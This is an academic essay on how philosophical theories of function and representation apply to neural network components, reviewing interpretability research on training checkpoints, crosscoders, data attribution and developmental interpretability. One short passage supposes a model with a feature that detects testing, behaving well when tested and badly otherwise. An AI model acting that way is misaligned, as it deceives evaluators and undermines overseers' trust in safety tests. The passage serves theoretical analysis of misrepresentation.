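Butlin agrees with Williams that intentions matter, but he counts only the intentions that shaped the system. He argues that explaining behaviour by what a state represents means appealing to a disposition that an earlier selection process formed, and a use that begins after the system is finished did not help form that disposition.

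A model trained only to predict text might tell someone that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, because many web pages say so. On Butlin's view, the states behind this answer may accurately represent which sentences are common. On Williams's view, the same states fail if people use the model to answer factual questions, because they do not carry the fact that the answer requires. Williams's verdict matches the user's complaint, but Butlin's is more useful for choosing a remedy, because it implies that the model did what its training rewarded and that more training on similar text would not help. The two views differ less for current chatbots, because developers fine-tune them for the kind of work people give them.

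Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, develops a historical account for a simpler kind of system, word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses for words. Word2Vec, an early method for producing embeddings, adjusts these lists to help predict which words appear near each other. Mallory uses a consumer-based version of teleosemantics, in which a representation's content depends on what must be true for the mechanism that uses it to do its job. He concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

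On this analysis, the embeddings for "dog" and "fox" can be close together without being wrong, because both words appear near "fur" and "den". They would be wrong only if the words did not share such contexts. Mallory also argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what the embeddings represent, much as moving a pin on a map corresponds to moving across the land. An error would then have a size and a direction, whereas the firing of a dog feature is usually just right or wrong. Someone using the embeddings to sort animal photographs by their captions could still object that dogs and foxes end up together. On Mallory's account, the fault lies in the decision to use facts about words as a guide to animals.

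### Where the standard of use runs out

The standard of use works best when everybody wants the same thing from a system. The rangers and the farmer could run identical copies of the model, and the same activity on the same photograph would be a failure for the rangers and a success for the farmer. Someone writing a bug report can simply name the user. The difference is more awkward for a theory of content, because the feature would represent dogs in one copy and animals that might raid a henhouse in the other, even though both copies compute the same thing.

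Users' purposes can also conflict with the developer's. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give safe advice and a fraudster uses it to write phishing emails. Since Williams's definition includes design, deployment and use, the chatbot seems to have both functions. A feature that makes it refuse the fraudster contributes to the company's purpose and obstructs the fraudster's. Most people would say the feature is working, but the abstract contains no rule for ranking the purposes. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme whose members include Williams, lists how user and designer intentions influence component functions among its research questions.

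The definition can apply to a model that nobody has deployed yet, because it also covers what people design a system to do. A laboratory testing a future medical assistant can already treat a missed symptom as a failure. If the laboratory hasn't decided what the model is for, it can still say that a feature would fail if a hospital used the model for diagnosis. The definition is harder to apply when researchers train a small model only to study it. Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models to make circuits easier to understand, and a quote detector serves that purpose only indirectly, by being a part that researchers can understand. They can say that the detector fails when it misses a quotation mark only if they judge it by the task that training rewarded, which was predicting code.

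The most serious difficulty concerns behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose that a model has a feature that is active when the model is being tested, and that the model behaves well when the feature is active and badly when it is not. The feature contributes to nothing that people want from the system, so on Williams's account it has no deployment function and cannot malfunction or misrepresent. Yet a safety researcher would want to say that the feature represents being tested, and that it is in error if it is inactive during a test.

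Training history may provide a standard by which the feature is in error when it fails to activate during a test. If the model got higher rewards by behaving differently under test, training may have kept the feature because it tracked tests. The system as a whole is also failing, as defenders of deployment functions could point out, because the developers wanted a model that behaves well everywhere. But that doesn't determine what the feature represents. By the developers' standard, the feature's error might even be welcome, since it caused the model to misbehave where someone could see it.

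The feature might also be a by-product that training never favoured. Then neither its history nor its use provides a standard for failure, and the researcher can only report that it is usually active during tests and that removing it changes how the model behaves. Those findings are enough to justify acting on it, just as engineers check bridges for rust even though rust has no function there.

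## Reconstructing what training selected a component for

The claim that training kept a component because it did F implies three things about the past: the component did F during training, doing F lowered the loss, and training strengthened or preserved the component for that reason. Saying that the component was "selected" also assumes that gradient descent is a form of selection, which isn't obvious, because natural selection acts on a population while gradient descent adjusts the weights of one network.

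### Whether gradient descent selects

Millikan's definition normally requires a component to be a copy of earlier ones, but a component that forms during a single training run is not a copy. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) drops this requirement. It defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some members of the population last longer than others. Neurons, for example, have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. The theory also covers trial-and-error learning, as when an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one.

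The reference to a population is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Critics pointed out that rocks tumbling down a mountain do wear each other away, so Garson later redefined a population as individuals of the same type that affect each other's prospects through their use of common resources. This definition includes two mice running for the same food pellet but excludes tumbling rocks.

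A single network can contain something like such a population. Take two components, A and B, that could each signal an open string. Each has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, and the network adds up their contributions:

output = (u × v for A) + (u × v for B)

If the right output is 1, the error is 1 − output, and gradient descent changes each incoming weight by

change in u = step size × error × v

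The rule for v is the same, with u in place of v. A component that already affects the output more therefore grows by larger amounts, so its past effects help explain its present strength. If both of A's weights start at 0.2 and both of B's at 0.1, their initial contributions are 0.04 and 0.01. With small steps, both contributions grow by a factor of 20, and training ends with A contributing 0.8 and B 0.2. Without A, B would have grown to 1. Both components grow in response to the same error, so any error A removes can no longer drive B's growth. If error can count as a resource, this looks a lot like the competition in Garson's definition.

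Differential retention is harder to find. B ends up weaker than A but remains, and plain gradient descent has no step that removes it. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A component that does nothing to lower the loss then fades, while gradient updates maintain a useful one. This process is closer to one component outlasting another. A researcher who relies on Garson's theory should therefore identify the rivals and show that they faded, which is much more than people usually show when they write that training selected a feature.

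Several papers use a looser notion of selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats the network as a single entity whose state is its current weights, and holds that gradient descent performs cumulative selection on them. It considers the objection that the variation is not random, since the gradient steers it, and compares this to selective breeding. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder chooses among existing animals, whereas the training program calculates a better setting without trying the alternatives. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random starting weights, with gradient descent amplifying the patterns that reduce the error. This describes A and B quite well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls training a form of artificial selection, but does not say what the population is.

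The looser notion would require that a component did F during training, that doing F lowered the loss, and that the training program strengthened or maintained the component as a result. The component would not need to have had a rival. The requirement mentions a training program because feedback alone would attribute functions to too many things. A stream deepens its bed by flowing through it, so the bed is deep partly because it carries water, but carrying water is not its function. Unlike a stream, a training program computes a score and changes the weights to improve it.

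A critic could call this restriction as arbitrary as the copying requirement that Garson rejects. One defence uses Millikan's notion of a derived function, which an item gets from the device that produced it. Garson reports that the philosopher Brandon Conley applied this notion to connections in the brain. Engineers copy and reuse training programs because they lower the loss, so the programs have functions even on the traditional theory, and the components they build could have derived functions. A component then doesn't need rivals in the network to have a function, but someone still has to find out how it lowered the loss.

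### Comparing checkpoints

The simplest evidence comes from measuring a component at several checkpoints and comparing its growth with changes in the loss on relevant text. If a quote detector grows stronger while the loss at closing quotation marks falls, the detector may have caused the drop. But timing alone is weak evidence, because thousands of other components change over the same steps.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, added a measure of how strongly the loss bears on a property at each moment. At 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, they trained probes to read 12 properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. They then calculated how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the activations, and what share of that sensitivity lay along the directions that the probe used:

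score = log₂(measured share ÷ share expected for random directions)

For a probe that uses 5 directions out of 1,000, the expected share is 0.5%. A measured share of 4% is eight times as large, which gives a score of 3. The researchers subtracted the score of a control probe trained on arbitrary labels and called the difference Concept Energy.

Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For parts of speech, Concept Energy then declined even though probes could still read the property. Someone who compared only late checkpoints would miss the period when the loss was most sensitive to that property. The method takes fairly little compute, since it requires only probes and gradients at saved checkpoints. However, it squares the gradients, so it doesn't show whether strengthening a signal would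 have raised or lowered the loss. The probe's directions may also differ from those of any component the network uses.

### Matching features across checkpoints

Features are harder to follow than neurons, because each checkpoint needs its own dictionary. Even autoencoders with identical training set-ups learn different features, a finding that *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) credits to Paulo and Belrose. Entry 812 at step 1,000 may therefore be unrelated to entry 812 at step 10,000. Researchers can match entries by how similarly they respond to the same text, as *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) does, or they can train a crosscoder.

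A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in activations from several checkpoints at once. For each piece of text it computes one shared list of strengths f, and it uses a separate set of directions to rebuild the activations x(t) of each checkpoint t:

x(t) ≈ b(t) + f₁d₁(t) + f₂d₂(t) + …

The penalty depends on each strength multiplied by the length of its direction, so training shrinks a direction almost to zero at checkpoints where it isn't needed. The length of d₁ at each checkpoint therefore shows whether feature 1 was present and how strong it was.

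In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features already existed in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted a long time. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

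They also estimated what the features contributed at each snapshot. One test used sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the plural subject from its verb. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase, and the features that contributed most changed during training. Removing tens of features was enough to disrupt the tasks they tested.

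In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement at three checkpoints and scaled the three values to add up to 1. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word piece "man" scored 0.52 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. Histories like these can rule out some selection claims. If the preposition feature already existed at an earlier checkpoint but didn't help with agreement then, helping with agreement cannot explain why it first formed.

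These results are partial evidence that a feature did F during training and that F was useful at the time, but they don't show that the feature grew because F was useful. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. One limitation is that the shared strengths make each entry respond to the same text at every checkpoint. If a component of the model first responded to quotation marks and later to brackets, the crosscoder would probably represent it as two features, one fading and one growing, so a change of function would look like a replacement. The memory and computation needed also grow in proportion to the number of snapshots, which limits how finely researchers can follow the changes.

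### Measuring how heads specialise

A component's growth is easier to explain if researchers know which text depends on it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured this by varying the weights of one attention head while holding the rest of the network fixed:

estimate = scaling factor × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at current weights)

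A head's estimated coefficient is low if many nearby settings of its weights work equally well. If small variations in the weights raise the loss by 0.02 on average for one head and by 0.005 for another, the first head's estimate is four times as high. The coefficient is called "refined" because researchers can restrict it to one part of the network, one kind of text, or both.

The researchers tracked the estimate for each head of a small two-layer language model during training. The heads' curves were similar at first, then separated. Automatic grouping of the curves matched the types of head that the researchers had identified by other means. Two of the heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. At the end of training, these two had almost the same estimate on general text, but one had a significantly higher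 estimate on computer code. Ablation supported this difference, since removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

This ties a head to a kind of data, which neither timing nor matching does alone. The researchers conclude only that code may have had a significant influence on the head. That caution is right, since a head that is useful for code could have learned its skill from other repetitive text. The theory behind the estimates assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows the true values for transformers. The researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values. Each estimate also requires many samples of nearby weights, so covering many heads and checkpoints takes a lot of compute.

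### Tracing a component to its training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much individual training examples contributed to a component. They first chose a score for what the component does, such as how reliably an induction head attends to the right earlier token. They then asked how that score would change if a training example counted slightly more. For a component with a single weight, the answer is

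influence = −(slope of the example's loss × slope of the score) ÷ curvature of the loss

If the slope of the loss is −0.4, the slope of the score is 3, and the curvature is 2, the influence is 0.6. Raising the weight would lower the loss on this example and raise the score, so the example strengthens the component. Real components have many weights, and the researchers approximated the curvature because calculating it exactly would take too much computation.

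The most influential examples for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and meaningless strings of a few repeated characters. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Induction heads shared many of their influential examples with each other but few with other heads. One would expect this if training produced these heads because copying lowers the loss on repetitive text.

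Even with the approximation, scoring the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues scored only the data from the period when the heads emerged. Their method also leaves out indirect influence. An induction head depends on an earlier head that tracks the previous token, so an example that strengthens the earlier head also helps the induction head, but the score doesn't include this effect.

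### Changing the training itself

An estimate of influence is a prediction about what would happen with different data. To test such predictions, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads emerged. They kept the original settings, data order and random seeds. When they blocked the updates from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Blocking or repeating the same number of random examples made little difference.

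The heads eventually reached similar scores in all of these runs. In the smallest model, the induction score still rose when the researchers blocked 95% of the examples in the window. The influential files therefore affected when the heads formed much more than whether they did. This counts against any claim that training kept induction heads for handling XML. The influential examples have repetition in common, and ordinary text contains enough of it to produce the heads more slowly.

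The same changes to the data also affected how much the models' predictions improved over a long passage. That fits the idea that induction heads lower the loss by using earlier text, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some other factor might affect both.

Removing whole examples is an imprecise test of a selection claim, because a model learns many things from each example. A more precise experiment would remove only the benefit of F. For the quote detector, researchers could leave the code unchanged but exclude closing quotation marks from the loss. If the detector then failed to form, its help in predicting closing marks would be part of the reason it normally forms. If it still formed, some other benefit must be sufficient. Each such test requires another training run, and Chen and colleagues found retraining too expensive for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters,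 so they only inspected the influential examples for those models.

### Who has the checkpoints

Most of this research uses Pythia because its developers published 154 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, along with the details needed to repeat the training. OLMo and BLOOM, two other families of open models, also have public checkpoints. The companies behind the most capable models generally don't release intermediate checkpoints or training data, and even models with downloadable weights often come only in their final form. Outsiders can test what a component of such a model does, but they have to infer its history from other models.

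Developers can better reconstruct what training selected a component for if they saved checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, and 154 checkpoints take up about 2 terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with training. But developers have to save them before anyone knows which component will matter, and a researcher who wants to resume training exactly also needs the optimiser's internal state and the order of the data.

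### Selection of and selection for

Even a complete record may not show which of a component's properties training selected it for. Sober's *The Nature of Selection* distinguishes "selection of" from "selection for" using a child's toy, which Artiga (2011) describes in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. The toy is a cylinder with three levels separated by layers with holes, which are smaller in the lower layer. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. After shaking, only small red balls reach the bottom. There has been selection of red balls and of small balls, but selection only for smallness, because a small ball of another colour would also have reached the bottom and a large red one would not.

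The distinction works well for some side effects in networks. A quote detector might lower the loss by helping to close strings, and also make the word "the" slightly more likely inside them, which doesn't lower the loss. Training kept a detector with both effects, but only the first helps explain why. Researchers can establish this by calculating how much each effect changed the loss at earlier checkpoints.

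It works less well when two properties always occur together and the component responds to both. Consider a unit that receives two inputs, x₁ for "dog" and x₂ for "grass", and computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In every training photograph, either both are present (both inputs are 1 and the right output is 1) or both are absent (all three are 0). The weights start at 0.4 and 0. With half the squared error as the loss, each photograph of a dog on grass changes both weights by the same amount:

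change = step size × (1 − w₁ − w₂)

With a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows.

| Dog photographs seen | Dog weight | Grass weight | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.060 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.108 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 0.668 | 0.268 | 0.064 |
| In the limit | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.000 |

The loss record cannot show whether training selected the unit for detecting dogs or for detecting grass. If the starting weights had been 0 and 0.4 instead, the loss would have been the same at every step, and the weights would have ended at 0.3 and 0.7. The update record cannot show this either, because both weights received the same updates.

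Testing the unit on dogs and grass separately shows what it does now. It outputs 0.7 for a dog without grass and 0.3 for grass without a dog. Training added 0.3 to each weight, so the difference of 0.4 was already there at the start. A researcher without the first checkpoint would not know this and could easily conclude that training favoured dogs.

Sober's test does not single out one property here. If the photographs had contained dogs but no grass, the dog weight would have risen to 1 and the grass weight would have stayed at 0. If they had contained grass but no dogs, the grass weight would have risen to 1 and the dog weight would have stayed at 0.4. Both properties affected the result, whereas the colour of the balls did not. Artiga argues that the same is true of the frog's signal. Frogs caught things that were both flies and food, and both facts help to explain why the signal evolved,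 so a test that separates causes from non-causes cannot single out either one.

Some philosophers try to decide what a frog's signal represents by asking what frogs would have evolved to detect if flies had not been food. Artiga objects that this supposition changes the outcome as well as the cause. Frogs in such a world might have died out or evolved a different mechanism, and it is hard to see why that should determine what an actual frog's signal represents.

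The objection also applies to retraining. Engineers could add photographs of dogs indoors, labeled 1, and of empty lawns, labeled 0. The weights would then move to 1 and 0, and training would have selected the new unit for detecting dogs. This is a good way to build a better detector, but it doesn't show that the original training selected the original unit for dogs rather than grass. The original photographs support at most the claim that training selected the original unit for responding to dogs and grass together.

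## Cases where training history corrected a reading of the finished network

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues that researchers rely too heavily on the finished network. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she compares them to naturalists before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was a generous host. They could not easily see that the bird was being tricked, because they did not consider how the cuckoo's role had evolved. Saphra uses "creationism" to mean interpreting a model from its final state alone.

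Saphra lists several reasons a neat pattern in a finished model can be misleading. It may be a vestige that mattered earlier in training but matters little now, like the human tailbone. It may be a side effect that never mattered. It may have been a stepping stone, as light sensing was for the complex eye. Or it may have competed with something better, as a keen sense of smell can lead an animal to rely less on its eyes.

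She recommends repeating the analysis on several checkpoints, and gives an example from her own work. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the models formed distinct clusters, which handled new data differently. They suspected that training runs could get trapped in one cluster or the other, but the runs in the worse cluster might just have been slower and would have moved to the better one in time. The final weights alone could not show which explanation was right. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better one.

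She concedes that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present, or that some information remains readable inside a model. She also concedes that watching training can't establish causes without experiments.

In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. Someone might find a neuron that activates before French text and show that increasing its activity produces more French, and still not know why the model has such a neuron. She also doubts causal tests such as ablation. Shutting off a neuron may ruin a model's French because the neuron interacts strongly with other parts, even if it has little to do with French. A better experiment on the finished network might resolve that doubt, but ablation cannot reveal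 how the neuron originated.

Saphra's view has become a research programme. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, the central claim of "developmental interpretability" is that many properties that are hard to analyse at one checkpoint can be understood through the process that produced them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, make a similar case in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. One of their main examples of a misleading pattern is the class-selective neuron.

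### Class-selective neurons and the first epoch

A class-selective neuron in an image classifier responds much more strongly to one category, such as cats, than to the others. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognises cats by means of its cat neurons. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity as

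selectivity = (mean response to the favourite class − mean response to the rest) ÷ (sum of those two means)

A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. The score is 0 for a neuron with no preference and close to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class.

The study used ResNet-50, a common image network, trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on the ImageNet photographs. In the first three of the finished network's four successive modules, removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing neurons at random. The selective neurons mattered more only in the last module, just before the network's decision. Earlier studies had found much the same in other networks, so ablation, or removing neurons, had already corrected the assumption that a network relies most on its selective neurons. But nobody knew why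 training produces selective neurons in the earlier modules if the network hardly needs them.

In the training checkpoints, selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell to a lower level in the first three modules and settled there, but it stayed high in the last module. When the researchers repeated the ablations at each stage, removing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, most clearly in the first and third modules. Removing random neurons did about the same damage throughout training.

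They also changed the training itself, by adding a penalty for selectivity in the first three modules:

loss = classification error + strength × average selectivity

A penalty of strength 20 made the network significantly less accurate for the rest of training if it began before the first epoch. If it began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as with no penalty. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons are left over from a critical period when the network needs them to learn successfully.

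The evidence that selectivity is a vestige is good, but it does not show that the network needs selectivity early in training. Even in the early epochs, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones. When the researchers switched off the penalty on selectivity after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more further epochs. A strong penalty on a network with random weights may also disrupt more than selectivity, since it made the network predict some classes too often for a few epochs. Ranadive and colleagues say they do not know how early selectivity helps. They suggest that the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, so its later layers can reuse crude class signals from the earlier ones.

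Saphra told Quanta that preventing selective neurons from forming improves performance. This agrees with some earlier experiments, in which Leavitt and Morcos sometimes saw accuracy rise when they discouraged selectivity in smaller networks, but not with the result of applying a strong selectivity penalty from the start of ResNet-50's training. A penalty of strength 1 made little difference regardless of when it began.

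The training history was essential for explaining the origin of these neurons, because no test on the finished network could have revealed what they did in the first epoch. It was less important for deciding what they do now. Still, if a component's importance declined during training, a weak ablation result is more likely to mean that the component now does little, and less likely to mean that another part compensates for its removal. Usefulness in the first epoch may explain why the neurons formed, but it doesn't explain why some selectivity remained. Perhaps removing it would have reduced the training loss very little.

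### A suspected vestige that decides unfamiliar cases

A component may look like a vestige only because researchers tested it on familiar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or not. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((())(", which satisfy only the first rule.

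Most models followed one rule or the other. A few followed neither and instead used a shortcut, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because it accepts half of the unacceptable ones. All of these models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that tends to remove unused parts of a network. Other one-layer models also scored as if they were using the shortcut at some earlier checkpoints.

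Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a vestigial circuit, which the models learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on others. They inferred this from behaviour and did not isolate the circuit. If they are right, the circuit is vestigial only on familiar strings, because it still determines the output on unfamiliar ones. Testing the finished model on unusual strings is enough to reveal the behaviour, but researchers can use the checkpoints to explain where it came from and could also use them to choose which unusual strings to test.

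A researcher could easily overlook such a circuit, as an ablation in the same study shows. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but changed substantially on the unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A small effect on familiar data is therefore poor evidence that a component has become vestigial.

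A component can also be unhelpful without being a vestige. In some deeper models, certain heads tracked the nesting of brackets but made the model worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Weight decay should remove vestiges, but it made these heads more common. Li and colleagues therefore think the heads are either side effects of learning the rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

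### Attention heads that follow grammar

Class-selective neurons looked more important in the finished network than they were, but the opposite happened with a pattern in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "builds" to its object, "nests", and another might link "nests" to "ugly". Researchers call this pattern syntactic attention structure and measure it by how often the best head for each relation picks out the right word.

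In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra reviews the early evidence that BERT depends on this structure. One group observed the specialised heads in 2019, and another found that removing such heads damages a model more than removing others. But when Saphra and her co-authors compared 25 finished models trained with different random seeds, they found no significant correlation between the strength of the structure and either the loss or how well the models handled grammar. Saphra points out that this doesn't show the heads are unimportant, because the models may have differed too little for any effect to show.

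The ablation result was also open to doubt. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes how a vestigial component could appear essential. Suppose a head once helped the model but now adds an unwanted signal of 5, which a later component always cancels by subtracting 5. Removing only the head leaves the −5 behind and damages the output, although the model would do just as well with both parts gone. Removing both together from the finished network could reveal this, but only if the experimenter knew which two to remove.

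Chen and colleagues examined the training process instead. In three runs with different seeds, the structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps in, just as the loss began to fall steeply. Immediately afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. This order suggests that the structure helped the models learn grammar, but something else could have caused both changes.

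To test this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ discourages such attention, and a negative λ encourages it. They trained three models with each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps. GLUE, in the last column, is a set of language tasks on which they fine-tuned the models.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP | GLUE |
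| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the researchers discouraged the structure throughout training, neither it nor the grammar scores spiked. When they encouraged it, both rose earlier than usual. These results are much stronger evidence than the timing alone, and they correct the impression left by the 25 finished models.

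The models without the structure scored 0.67 on BLiMP, compared with the usual 0.74. Guessing scores 0.5, so they kept about 70% of the usual gain over chance. This supports a more modest claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for developing grammatical abilities. They acknowledge that the model eventually represents some of what it needs in other ways. The penalty also discourages every head from attending to grammatically related words. These are often the most informative words in a sentence, so some of the damage may come from making them harder to use rather than from losing specialised heads.

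The experiment does not establish whether a normal finished BERT uses these heads for grammar. The penalty lasted throughout training in the models that did worse, so they lacked such heads both while learning and when tested. They might have needed the heads only for learning. To test this, one could let the heads form, wait for the grammar scores to rise and only then introduce the penalty, as Ranadive and colleagues did with selectivity. If the scores stayed high, the model would not depend permanently on the heads, although it might have replaced them during the extra training. Determining whether it uses them at a given moment would still require a careful ablation at that moment.

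The last row of the table adds a complication that researchers could not have found by studying a single finished model. Briefly discouraging the structure improved the loss slightly, and the spike then came earlier. Chen and colleagues think the model learned a different strategy during that time, one that normally competes with syntactic attention. The improvement in loss was no longer significant after longer training. When the researchers discouraged the structure for too long, it never spiked.

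### A circuit whose parts did not develop together

The parts of a finished circuit can work together so well that they seem to have developed for the same purpose. One well-studied circuit helps a model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads copy names towards the output, and others suppress the name that has appeared twice. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed this ability through the training checkpoints of several Pythia models.

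Early in training, the models got worse at the task. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the wrong one in only 31.7% of prompts, where chance is 50%. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period. Nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights also fell below chance.

Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the model's activity at the second "John" with activity from a prompt that had a different name there. They measured the score for the right name minus the score for the repeated one.

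| Checkpoint | Unchanged | After replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 |

The activity at that position harmed the model's choice early in training and became essential to it later. At step 2,000, a group of heads was copying the repeated name towards the output, and replacing their output with an average raised the difference in scores by 0.804. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was hardly working yet, and gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". Putting that head's final weights into the early checkpoints of three models gave them 35% to 68% of the improvement they would normally make by the end of training.

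The checkpoints show that the early copying heads were making the model worse at naming the right person. This is evidence against the explanation suggested by the finished circuit, that training built its parts because together they name the right person. Copying earlier words probably lowered the loss on other kinds of text, although the experiments don't test this. The explanation is more plausible for the suppressing head, which grew stronger as the models recovered. The transplant shows that this head's weights improve performance on the task, but it doesn't show that the head developed for that reason.

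Better tests of the finished model would describe its current circuit more accurately, but they could not have revealed this earlier arrangement. Someone who only wants to know how the model now chooses "Mary" does not need to know about the earlier arrangement.

### Features that last through training

Researchers can also use training history to choose what to test in the finished network. Stecher and colleagues tracked features across seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, they identified 51 long-lived features, meaning those they could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Of these, 37 were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

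The researchers then removed all 51 features from the finished model at once and measured the rise in loss. For comparison, they removed 49 shorter-lived features that came from the same layers and had a similar place in a hierarchy of broad and narrow features. They also removed a third group from the bottom of that hierarchy, matched by layer and by how often the features were active. The figures are in nats, the usual unit of a language model's loss, with 95% intervals in brackets.

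| Features removed together | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Shorter-lived, similar place in the hierarchy | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A 0.90-nat rise in loss reduces the model's geometric mean probability for the correct token to about 41% of its original value, and a 0.57-nat rise reduces it to about 57%.

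In the smaller model, the intervals for the long-lived and shorter-lived features overlap considerably, so the difference of 0.33 is weak evidence that persistence matters. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, especially when both measurements use the same text, and an interval for the difference itself would be more informative. The evidence from the larger model is much stronger because its intervals are far apart and the gap reappeared each time the researchers repeated the experiment with a different random start. But its results are harder to explain, because the features at the bottom of the hierarchy mattered more than the shorter-lived features above them, the reverse of what happened in the smaller model.

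Removing features one at a time did not reveal any of this, because the average effect was about the same at every level of the hierarchy. The joint ablation needs only the finished model, but the training history identified which 51 of the smaller model's 2,408 active features to test together, out of more than 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets.

Measurements of the finished model might have identified much the same set of features. Six properties of a feature's activity at step 1,000 predicted fairly well which features would last, and the most informative was how widely that activity was spread across the text. If the long-lived features are also active more often or more strongly in the finished model than the shorter-lived ones, that alone could explain the difference in loss. Comparing groups matched on frequency and strength of activity would test this.

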